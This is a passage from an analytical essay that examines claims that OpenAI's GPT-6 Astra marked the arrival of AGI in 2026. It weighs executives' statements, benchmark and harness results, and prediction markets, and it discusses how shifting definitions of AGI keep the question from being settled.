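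Forecasters also disagree on narrower questions, so their disagreement isn't only about how AGI is worded. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. If that pattern continues, the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is probably too late, however its panelists define AGI.

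Some forecasters now avoid the term "AGI". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi says that people who talk about AI timelines mean different things, and that the careful ones specify which. He makes forecasts for AI that can fully automate AI research and for AI that can do all digital tasks, and he puts the chance of the first arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These forecasts make clear which abilities he is predicting, though someone would still have to decide what "fully" and "all" mean.

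## The claim that GPT-6 Astra opened "the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By 6 September, OpenAI's president and the head of its preferred chip supplier had both said that AGI was here. Neither defined the term, and OpenAI did not make the claim in its launch materials.

### Who said what

Days before the launch, Altman called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. He saw no significance in declaring AGI. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that in the same podcast interview he said AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that many people would say current models had reached it. At that point the public had seen only Astra's predecessors.

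Brockman was more enthusiastic but no more exact. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said that "in some ways" we were "into the AGI era now". He thought OpenAI's previous model might already have crossed most people's threshold for AGI, or that Astra or the next model might. This is a claim about people's opinions, so a poll about each model could test it. The next model may take a while to judge, because OpenAI has since abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

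At the press briefing on 3 September, Brockman singled out Astra. He said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there", as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. (AGI Society credits the "personally" remark to the Stratechery interview, but it seems to come from the briefing.)

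When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract because the Microsoft clause was gone. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* and Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* both point out that the launch materials do not call Astra AGI either.

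Brockman was therefore giving a personal opinion of a kind that nobody can show to be wrong. Even the clairvoyant, who cannot read minds, could not check whether he held it. The Swiss newspaper report *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* (Blick) calls this shift convenient, because nobody can refute AGI as long as it is a feeling.

Brockman had not committed himself to either of OpenAI's definitions of AGI, but many readers got a firmer version of his remark. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) set it beside OpenAI's looser definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans. Blick and Business Standard compared it with the definition in the company's charter.

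Nvidia's Jensen Huang was blunter, posting on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting his company's hardware, on which OpenAI had trained Astra (The Free Press Journal, *'AGI Has Arrived'*). But he had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" on Lex Fridman's podcast in March. He was responding to Fridman's definition of AGI as an AI that could essentially do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*).

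Huang pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to last. His example, in The Hans India's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived*, was an AI agent that creates a little app that a few billion people use for 50 cents each. Two billion users would bring in $1 billion, even if they all lost interest a few months later. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By his own account, an AI could reach the billion-dollar figure without being able to do his job, which Fridman's definition also required.

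If AGI already existed in March, it could not have arrived with Astra in September. Either Huang changed what he meant by the term, or he announced the same arrival twice. His September post gave no definition that would show which.

### The evidence from office work

Brockman's argument, as Blick summarises it, is that a single system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, through the same interfaces that people use. He told Stratechery that engineers used to write a special connector for each program an AI had to operate, and that an AI could not use software without a suitable interface. Astra can work from the screen, with a mouse and keyboard, so in principle it can use almost any software an office worker can. This ability is better evidence of generality than a very high score in one subject.

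The published results show clear progress on such work:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | complex professional tasks in real software | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | business workflows with several steps | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Astra also needed about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for Sol. But it scored 41.4%, less than half the available marks. The published figures compare Astra only with other models, so they don't show whether it outperforms office workers or falls well short of them on these tasks.

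OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives more prominence to scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit security flaws. These scores are impressive, but few people solve such problems or exploit security flaws for a living.

GDPval would have been more relevant, because OpenAI designed it to compare models with professionals on paid work. It is unclear whether OpenAI published a GDPval score for Astra. Blick says the launch gave further indications of the model's performance on GDPval but no single value that would decide the AGI question. This could mean that there was no score or that the score was inconclusive. Live Science, Business Standard and AGI Society list no GDPval score among the launch results. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra well below Sol on its own version of the test, according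 to Live Science, but that version includes no human work for comparison.

The same firm's general index also showed no large improvement. At launch Astra scored 61, the same as Sol, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. Live Science says that this contradicts OpenAI's results. That is too strong, because a model can get better at operating computers while its average over other tests stays the same. But anyone who judges AGI by such an average would have to count Fable 5.1 as AGI before counting Astra.

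### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The most widely quoted evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a test based on François Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than skill itself. Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC test in 2019, argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data. If a person reaches a certain standard at chess after 2,000 games and a program reaches it after 20 million, they play equally well, but the person learned far more from each game.

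His full formula averages over many tasks and ways of learning them. In simplified form, the score for mastering one task is

difficulty of generalisation / (priors + experience)

The numerator measures how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Suppose two systems master equally difficult tasks, each starting with 10 units of priors. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 90, the first scores five times as high, because its priors and experience total 20 units and the other's total 100.

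ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, similarly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Voss, who equated general intelligence with the ability to learn anything, would probably have agreed. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI only by results.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and counted how many actions they took. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this excludes people who didn't finish, the baseline is probably harder to beat than a typical person would be.

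With its reasoning effort set to maximum and with software that preserved its earlier reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The result is more persuasive because ARC Prize had thought that AI might learn to solve the games but would need much more trial and error than people.

However, counting actions measures only the experience a player gains inside the game. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs before it played its first level, and Chollet's formula counts any relevant knowledge it gained from that training as part of its priors. People also bring a lifetime of experience. ARC Prize tries to make the comparison fair by designing games that require only very basic knowledge, such as how objects behave, but it can't measure how much Astra's training helped. The result shows that the finished model learns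 these games quickly, but it doesn't refute Bach's objection that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the entire internet.

ARC Prize's definition also does not specify which resource a system must use as efficiently as a human. Astra needs fewer actions than a human but much more money. Its cheapest run with preserved reasoning cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, so the same sum would have paid for about 975 completed games, far more than the test set contains.

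### One model, two scores

Astra has two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls things such as what the model can remember.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes, so it loses anything it worked out but did not write down. It wrote its notes in its own compressed code. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

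The Provider Adapter harness runs the same model on the same games, but it also lets Astra use the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. The harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they fit in the context window.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
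| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, maximum on one harness and high on the other. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 45 points when both use high effort. Memory matters more than effort here, since Astra scores 96.7% with preserved memory and no extra reasoning, but only 62.7% with notes alone and maximum reasoning. It was also faster and cheaper with the adapter, presumably because it did not have to work things out again.

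The table explains why the score OpenAI reported changed around the launch. According to Fortune, as Live Science recounts, a draft that OpenAI gave reporters before the launch listed 98.6%, but the public page listed 99.9%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, saw this and other changes as "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small adjustments to get the best possible score. But both figures are in ARC Prize's own results. OpenAI seems to have replaced the score at maximum effort with the highest of the six scores, which makes the result look better, but only slightly, because all six are above 96%. The table does not explain another change, in which the reported rate of invented facts went from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back to 4.2%.

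Picking the best score also led AGI Society and Business Standard to combine results from two different runs. Both reported the 99.9% score alongside the finding that Astra used fewer actions than people on 96% of levels, but that finding comes from the maximum-effort run, which scored 98.6%.

The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, because every model gets the same help. For comparing Astra with people, the adapter seems closer to the conditions the human participants had. They could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, although they had no notepad. With the Standard harness, Astra has a notepad but doesn't keep its earlier reasoning.

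Brockman would presumably agree, since he told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system remembers through its weights, written notes or some other method. But he also said that writing things in a scratchpad had taken models "unreasonably far". On ARC-AGI-3, Astra got less than two-thirds of the way with notes alone.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third setup, which let it write and run code. In one maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. This is strong evidence that Astra is useful, but the participants had no such tools, so Astra's results in this setup can't be compared with theirs.

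### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's performance a major milestone and a step change, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals. In many real problems, such as starting a business or raising a child, people have to decide what to aim for, and the rules change along the way.

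The same article contains a second reason, although ARC Prize does not use it. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so by this criterion it falls short even on the test that is supposed to show its generality. Someone who thinks the Standard harness unfairly deprives a model of its memory will reject this argument, but their objection is to the test conditions rather than the score.

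Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, had given a broader criterion in 2025. In Scientific American's *Tests that AIs Often Fail and Humans Ace Could Pave the Way*, he said that AGI will exist once nobody can think of a problem that people can solve and AI can't. Under this criterion, one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim of AGI. Confirming the claim is much harder, because someone could still find a counterexample later. To make confirmation possible, the criterion would need a deadline and a named group to search for counterexamples.

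Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, expects people to find simple failings in Astra quickly. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if it had no trivial failings at tasks an eight-year-old could do. He is probably right, given how uneven AI abilities have been so far, but the article does not report an example, and his claim remains a prediction until someone finds one.

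Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But her premise supports a different conclusion, that nobody can establish whether Astra is AGI.

### Other tests and other verdicts

On 10 September, AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, from Turing's imitation game to robot students and Google DeepMind's levels. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the comparison separates tests of Astra itself from results of earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which the Society found no comparable evidence. The Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra is AGI, though tests that nobody has run do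 not count as failures.

Astra itself took ARC-AGI-3, but for the imitation game, or Turing test, the Society relies on earlier GPT models. It is probably safe to assume that Astra can converse as well as they did, but new models do not keep every ability of earlier ones. According to Live Science, Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning about long documents.

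The Society also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers cannot explain from its design. This was hard to do when people wrote programs line by line. Developers can rarely explain in detail how a large neural network produced a particular output, even a dull one, so passing now may show more about the limits of their understanding than about the machine's creativity.

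OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluid flow, is also weak evidence for a claim about Astra alone. OpenAI disclosed it within days of the launch, but a more capable internal model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Independent mathematicians still had to scrutinise the result when the Society wrote. The charter's plural "systems" might allow the two models to count together.

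The Society included ten tasks that Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet at the end of 2024. Completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. In a comment on the launch, quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of them. One task is to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Astra's similar-sounding work on the Navier–Stokes proof does not show that Astra can do this for proofs in general, because it involved a single proof from another OpenAI model.

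The market research firm Forrester reached a different verdict. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* classes Astra as "competent" AGI on the firm's own scale. According to Diario TI, that scale considers learning, collaboration and building tools. Forrester's analysts concede that Astra learns only within a session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. With those limits, it would be hard to call Astra "highly autonomous", as the charter requires. Forrester's "competent" also differs from Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI", which must match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.

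Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. After Huang's post, Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester replies that Marcus had helped write a definition, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, but now preferred the ten tasks in his bet, several of which it says look more like superintelligence. Forrester has a point about the tasks' difficulty, since they include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. But the bet predates the definition, which came out in October 2025, so Marcus did not invent a harder test in response to Astra.

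He could have reached the same verdict using the definition he signed. If Astra learns only within a session, as Forrester accepts, it would lose points for long-term memory storage and fall short of the required 100%.

### Bets on an announcement

Some bettors' money depended on whether Brockman had expressed an opinion or made a declaration. The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi have offered announcement markets, which pay if OpenAI says it has achieved AGI, whether or not it has. One Kalshi contract had a deadline of 1 October 2026, four weeks after the briefing. It is unclear how Kalshi settled it or how much the launch moved prices on either site.

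The same remarks could settle a contract differently depending on its rules. If the contract requires an official announcement by OpenAI, it should resolve to no, because the launch materials contained no such claim and Brockman avoided making one when reporters asked. If a public statement by a senior executive is enough, "I do think we're there" probably qualifies, although a trader on the losing side could argue that "for me personally" meant he was not speaking for the company. If the contract depends on news reports, The Next Web's headline supports a yes, but Business Standard's article supports a no.

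Nearly identical contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket could also settle in opposite ways because the two sites judge outcomes differently. Kalshi decides the outcome of its own contracts. Polymarket has generally used a system in which somebody proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, others can challenge it, and holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote if the dispute continues. Some of those voters may have bets on the result.

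However it is settled, the price of such a contract is a poor guide to the chance of AGI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI will exist by the deadline, and that OpenAI would announce it 20% of the time if it existed and 5% of the time if it didn't. The chance of an announcement is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 9.5%. If OpenAI's leaders decide that declarations are pointless, as Altman suggested, the 20% might fall to 5%. A contract that pays $1 would then be worth 5 cents, however likely AGI was.

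## How the definitions differ and how drift blocks a verdict

People can settle a bet on an announcement just by checking what a company has said, but to settle whether AGI exists they have to choose a definition, and the main ones differ in almost every respect. The last column of the table records definitional drift, in which a term stays the same but its definition's wording, the interpretation of that wording, the test for meeting it or the judge changes over time.

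| Definition | What it measures | Compared with | Threshold | Who decides | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | paid work | "humans" | better at "most" of it | nobody named | reading |
| Microsoft–OpenAI contract | paid work and, reportedly, potential profit | "humans" | the charter's, plus about $100 billion | OpenAI's board, later also an expert panel | test and judge |
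| Google DeepMind's levels | cognitive tasks | skilled adults | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile on most tasks | nobody named | reading |
| Score by Hendrycks and colleagues | ten mental abilities | a well-educated adult | 100 points out of 100 | nobody named | text, slightly |
| Transformative AI | effect on the world | the industrial revolution | a comparable change | nobody named | text and test |
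| Nadella's benchmark | world economic growth | no human group | 10% a year | nobody named | nothing known |
| Suleyman's test | money an AI agent makes | no human group | $1 million from $100,000 | nobody named | text |
| ARC Prize's definition | efficiency at learning new skills | "a human" | any skill a human can acquire | nobody named | test |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | four tests | varies by test | all four | Metaculus | title |
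| Metaculus, first general AI | four harder tests | varies by test | all four | Metaculus | text |
| AI Impacts' HLMI | every task | human workers | better and cheaper at all of them | nobody named | nothing between 2022 and 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | mainly non-physical occupations | 90th-percentile professional | better in all of them | majority of an expert panel | judge, as members change |

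### Drift and rivalry

A change in a definition's wording is the easiest kind of drift to catch, because anyone with an old copy can compare the two. Metaculus relaxed the exam requirement in its harder question, and Suleyman dropped the deadline from his test. Careless copying can also change the wording. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a study of how the leading AI products developed, starts its quotation from OpenAI's charter at "autonomous systems", leaving out "highly". A system that needs a person's approval every hour might meet the shortened definition but not the original.

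The way people interpret a definition can change even when its text does not. The wording of OpenAI's charter has stayed the same since 2018, but the company's leaders have described AGI as systems smarter than humans and later as a continuum. Google DeepMind's researchers kept their scale but used the 99th percentile as their reference point for AGI in 2025 and the median human in 2026. This kind of drift is probably the hardest to notice, because a reader who looks up the original text finds it unchanged.

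If the report of a $100 billion condition is right, the test for AGI in the Microsoft contract has changed. The companies also changed who judges the claim by adding an expert panel. ARC Prize has kept its definition but replaced its tests. Aguilera Briones notes that the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of a private set of puzzles. A year later, GPT-6 Astra played the games of ARC-AGI-3. New tests are necessary once models master the old ones, but the scores from these two tests should not be plotted as a single trend.

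Some apparent drift is really a disagreement between definitions in use at the same time. In a single survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task and others when they would be able to do every occupation, and the median answers were 69 years apart. Companies' definitions differ too. Fletcher and Khan quote Google's definition as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft's account of the common view as AI that can "match human performance at all tasks". Suppose a machine does 80% of cognitive tasks exactly as well as people do and can't do the rest. It is AGI by Google's definition, but not by the one Microsoft describes, which requires all tasks, or by the charter's, which requires outperforming people. Dated copies of each text would not settle this disagreement, because the parties never shared a definition.

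### How a forecast can fall without a change of mind

A forecast of "AGI by 2028" with no definition attached combines beliefs about machines with beliefs about a word. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by the end of 2028 AI has a 0.9 chance of meeting an easy definition A, a 0.5 chance of meeting a harder definition B, and a 0.05 chance of meeting a very demanding definition C. She isn't sure which one "AGI" refers to, so she gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Her forecast is

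0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.61

A year later, people around her have begun to use the word more strictly, and her weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44

A newspaper would report that she had become more pessimistic about AI, though she had not changed her mind about any machine. The same arithmetic applies to a survey if the weights are the shares of respondents who have each definition in mind, so the average can move because different people answered.

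Drift can also make a forecast fall when the forecaster has become more optimistic. If good news about AI had raised her three probabilities to 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1 in that year, her overall forecast would still have fallen from 0.61 to about 0.51. Matching forecasts can be just as misleading, because they can hide different views. Somebody who gives the three definitions probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, with the original weights, also arrives at 0.61, but thinks the most demanding definition is eight times as likely to be met as she does.

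Scoring the forecast makes things worse. A common score is the squared error, (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Error if the resolver says AGI arrived | Error if the resolver says it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Suppose AI meets definition A by the deadline but not B or C. The 0.61 forecast will look better than the 0.44 one if the resolver then chooses A, and worse if the resolver chooses B or C. So the resolver's choice determines which forecaster appears to understand AI better, even when both have identical beliefs about it.

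If the definitions are nested, so that any AI that meets C also meets B and any that meets B also meets A, there is a 10% chance that AI meets none of them by the deadline and a 5% chance that it meets all three. In the other 85% of cases, AI meets some definitions but not others, so a resolver who is free to pick the definition can return either verdict.

The 0.61 forecast has a coherent meaning if each weight is the chance that the resolver will use that definition. It is then a forecast of what the resolver will announce, much like the Forecasting Research Institute's question about how a panel will vote. People who want to know what machines will be able to do need the three separate probabilities, which can't be recovered from the single number.

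### Whether evidence could end the argument

Better evidence about AI may or may not eventually bring people to agree on one definition. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, thought people would never agree on the proper use of some terms, including art, democracy and social justice. He began with the example of a painting. People who dispute whether it is painted in oils normally agree on what that means, and somebody can examine the paint to check. People who dispute whether it is a work of art disagree about the term itself. "Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness" is like the claim about oils, while "Astra is AGI" is like the claim about art.

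Gallie's main illustration is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no official judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for swerve. Each team's loyal supporters call it "the champions" because they sincerely believe it plays the game best, and they try to win over undecided spectators. No general principle can show which supporters are right, but their argument still has substance because each side can point to real merits.

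He set seven conditions for a term of this kind:

1. It names a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is complex, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank its parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the term and has some appreciation of their criteria.
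6. All sides derive their use from a shared exemplar, an original model whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that their competition sustains or develops what was good in the exemplar.

The last two conditions separate an essentially contested concept from one that is "radically confused", where people apply one word to different things and would stop arguing if they noticed. Aguilera Briones finds that intelligence, and by extension general intelligence, has several of Gallie's properties. The term names something people value, the concept is complex and open to revision, and people who use the word differently know that they disagree. He does not decide whether they share an exemplar. He predicts only that capability evidence alone will not end the disagreement.

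The exemplar matters a great deal, though, and for most of the definitions it seems to be the human being. ARC Prize stresses how quickly people learn, OpenAI's charter stresses the work they do for pay, and Hendrycks and colleagues stress the range of their mental abilities. They rank the features of the same exemplar differently, as Gallie's teams did with speed and direction. But the exemplar for transformative AI is the industrial revolution, and Nadella compared his growth benchmark to the same event. Those two concern a different achievement. Giving them a separate name should end that part of the dispute, while the argument over which human qualities matter most could continue indefinitely.

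The choice among human qualities involves values as well as facts. *Unsocial Intelligence*, a 2024 study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, attributes the lack of consensus on intelligence to "conflicting values" and adds that political, social and ethical values can and should shape what people count as intelligent. The charter's phrase "economically valuable work" is an example. Read in the usual way, it counts a nanny's work but not a parent's, though the two may do the same things all day. No benchmark result could show whether it is right to leave out the parent's work.

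Evidence still matters on Gallie's account. He imagined a wavering supporter who sees another team play superbly and changes sides, for reasons that even opponents of that team can respect. Similarly, someone who was undecided about current AI and thought learning efficiency was the core of intelligence could reasonably have moved towards calling it AGI after Astra's games. Someone who judged AI by its ability to do paid work would have had less reason to change their view, but some reason to take notice.

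### The case that the term is merely immature

Aguilera Briones says the standard view is that AGI lacks an agreed meaning because the science is young. He rejects this view, but the case for it deserves more attention than he gives it. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers could agree at two fixed points and disagree in between, and nobody could say which was right. An eighteenth-century philosopher might have concluded that temperature would always be contested, but physicists eventually settled the matter by connecting temperature to a theory of heat that favoured no particular liquid.

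Researchers' definitions of AGI also have more in common than the companies' do. Fletcher and Khan find a repeated emphasis on adaptation, learning, transfer and acting under constraints. Wang, for example, defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. If one of these approaches began to predict how AI systems would perform on tasks nobody had tested them on, researchers might abandon the others, as scientists usually do with rival hypotheses. Gallie himself stressed the contrast between contested concepts and scientific hypotheses, which scientists have accepted methods for rejecting.

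Temperature could be settled, though, only because the instruments measured roughly the same thing. Aguilera Briones says the levels, the CHC-based score and Chollet's approach "are not three estimates of one quantity" but three quantities. The results so far support him. GPT-5 scored very differently even on two tests of paid digital work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. A theory might one day explain that gap, but averaging the two scores would be meaningless.

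A maturing science can also split a term. Physicists had to separate heat from temperature before they could measure either properly. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions, including a proposal that similarly separates generality (the distribution of tasks a system can solve) from capability (how difficult a task it can solve on average). If the field adopted two such measures, researchers could settle many arguments about particular systems, but they would no longer be asking whether those systems are AGI.

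Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, goes further. She argues that general intelligence "does not refer to anything real" and that better science would replace the term. She compares it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, accepts much of this but replies that AGI was never mainly a scientific term. That reply fits the charter and the contract better than it fits Voss or Chollet, who were trying to describe intelligence.

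Gallie's account seems to fit the present dispute better than the comparison with temperature, but the argument is only twenty-odd years old, and physicists took more than two centuries to get from the first thermometers to an absolute scale. Advances in AI could also end most of the argument without agreement on what the term means. A robot that did every job better than people, learned new jobs as quickly as they do, and raised world growth to 30% a year would meet nearly every definition in the table. AGI claims will be hard to settle after AI meets the easiest definition and before it meets the hardest.

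### AGI relative to a choice of tasks

Even people who agreed about the nature of intelligence would have to decide which tasks to count. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove that no claim of AGI makes sense without that decision. He writes the claim as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system, T is the set of tasks, μ is the weight each task carries (in Legg and Hutter's formula, μ stood for an environment), Π is the scoring method, and B is the budget of computing, time and tools. The system must meet nine conditions. It must succeed at enough tasks, adapt to new ones, benefit from earlier experience, combine skills and cope with altered tasks. It must also pursue broadly stated goals, gain from using tools, accurately judge its chances of success and respect constraints.

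His central result is that the same system can be AGI under one set of weights and not under another. Suppose a system scores 0.9 at translation and 0.3 at plumbing, and the pass mark is 0.6. It passes if all the weight is on translation and fails if it is all on plumbing. This generalises the problem with "most" work in OpenAI's charter.

The proof correctly shows that a verdict can depend on the weights, which Majumdar builds into the definition at the start. His example uses two sets of weights that each contain a single task, which nobody would accept as a test of generality, and places the pass mark between the two scores. Testers would still have to find out whether the verdict on a real system depends on which of the seriously proposed weightings they use.

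Another of his results points to an exception. For a finite list of tasks, the lowest average score a system can get under any weighting equals its score on its worst task. So if a system reaches the pass mark on every task, its average also reaches it under any weighting. AI Impacts' definition sets an extremely high bar by requiring machines to do every task, so it depends on which tasks are listed but not on how they are weighted.

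Some of Majumdar's stronger claims go beyond his proofs. He writes that "arbitrarily small" changes to the weights can invalidate AGI. Suppose a definition allows a system to fail on 5% of tasks by weight, and the system fails on 3%. It would stop meeting that condition only if more than 2% of the total weight moved onto tasks it fails, so tiny changes can disqualify only a system already at the limit. His robustness theorem treats any harm from altering the tasks as disqualifying, but if the definition allows harm on 5% of tasks and an alteration harms performance on 1%, the system still qualifies.

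One conclusion appears to be backward. Majumdar uses a known result that limits the average gap between a system's performance on n practice tasks and its performance on all tasks to

√(2I / n)

where I is the information the adapted system carries about its practice tasks. With 100 tasks, the limit is 0.2 if I is 2 and 0.1 if I is 0.5. The less a system has memorised, the better its practice results predict its wider performance. Majumdar infers that a small I makes those results unreliable as evidence.

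He also argues that AGI is impossible to certify, using Rice's theorem, a result about what programs can determine about other programs. If the theorem applies, no single procedure can read the code of every possible system and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. Testers could still examine one particular system. The theorem also probably doesn't apply when every system must stop within a fixed budget, because testers could run the system on every task in a finite list.

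An earlier result is a bigger obstacle to a definition that requires no choice of tasks. Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to environments with short descriptions. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) notes that a description's length depends on the language it is written in, and that the right choice of language can make any software agent optimal. For example, a maze might take 2 bits to describe in one language and 6 in another, while a card game takes 6 and 2. An agent that collects full reward in the maze and none in the card game gets 1/4 from these two environments in the first language and 1/64 in the second. An agent that collects full reward only in the card game gets the reverse, so the ranking of the two agents depends on the language.

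Majumdar's conclusion that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" is too harsh on forecasts with written criteria. Metaculus specifies its tests, the passing scores and a judge, which is most of what his notation requires. But his argument applies to a forecast of "AGI by 2028" with no criteria, where probabilities of 0.61 and 0.44 can both describe the same beliefs.

### New words for the same goal

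Drift can also happen when the term changes but the goal seems to stay the same. Sarma and colleagues describe AGI as a family of related concepts, so a more specific name could make claims easier to check. But several of the replacement terms have the same faults as "AGI".

Anthropic's leaders use at least three terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, prefers "powerful AI", roughly meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on long tasks by itself. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, the president, has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI, noting that Claude codes about as well as Anthropic's best engineers. Ben Mann, a co-founder, prefers "transformative AI", which he defines using what he calls the Economic Turing Test. An AI agent passes the test if it does a job and the employer then hires it without knowing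 that it is an AI. By Mann's definition, transformative AI exists once agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

Unlike the charter, Mann's version specifies how to weight jobs (by money instead of hours) and who judges (employers). But, like the charter, it doesn't specify which year's wages count. It would also be hard to run wherever the law required an AI to identify itself.

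Karnofsky and Cotra had already given "transformative AI" meanings of their own. In 2021 Karnofsky also proposed a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", which Sarma and colleagues describe as among the first attempts to make the automation of research the threshold. An AI that ran laboratories very well but could not do an office job might meet that threshold but not Mann's. People who switched to "transformative AI" to avoid the confusion over AGI now have to specify whose definition they mean.

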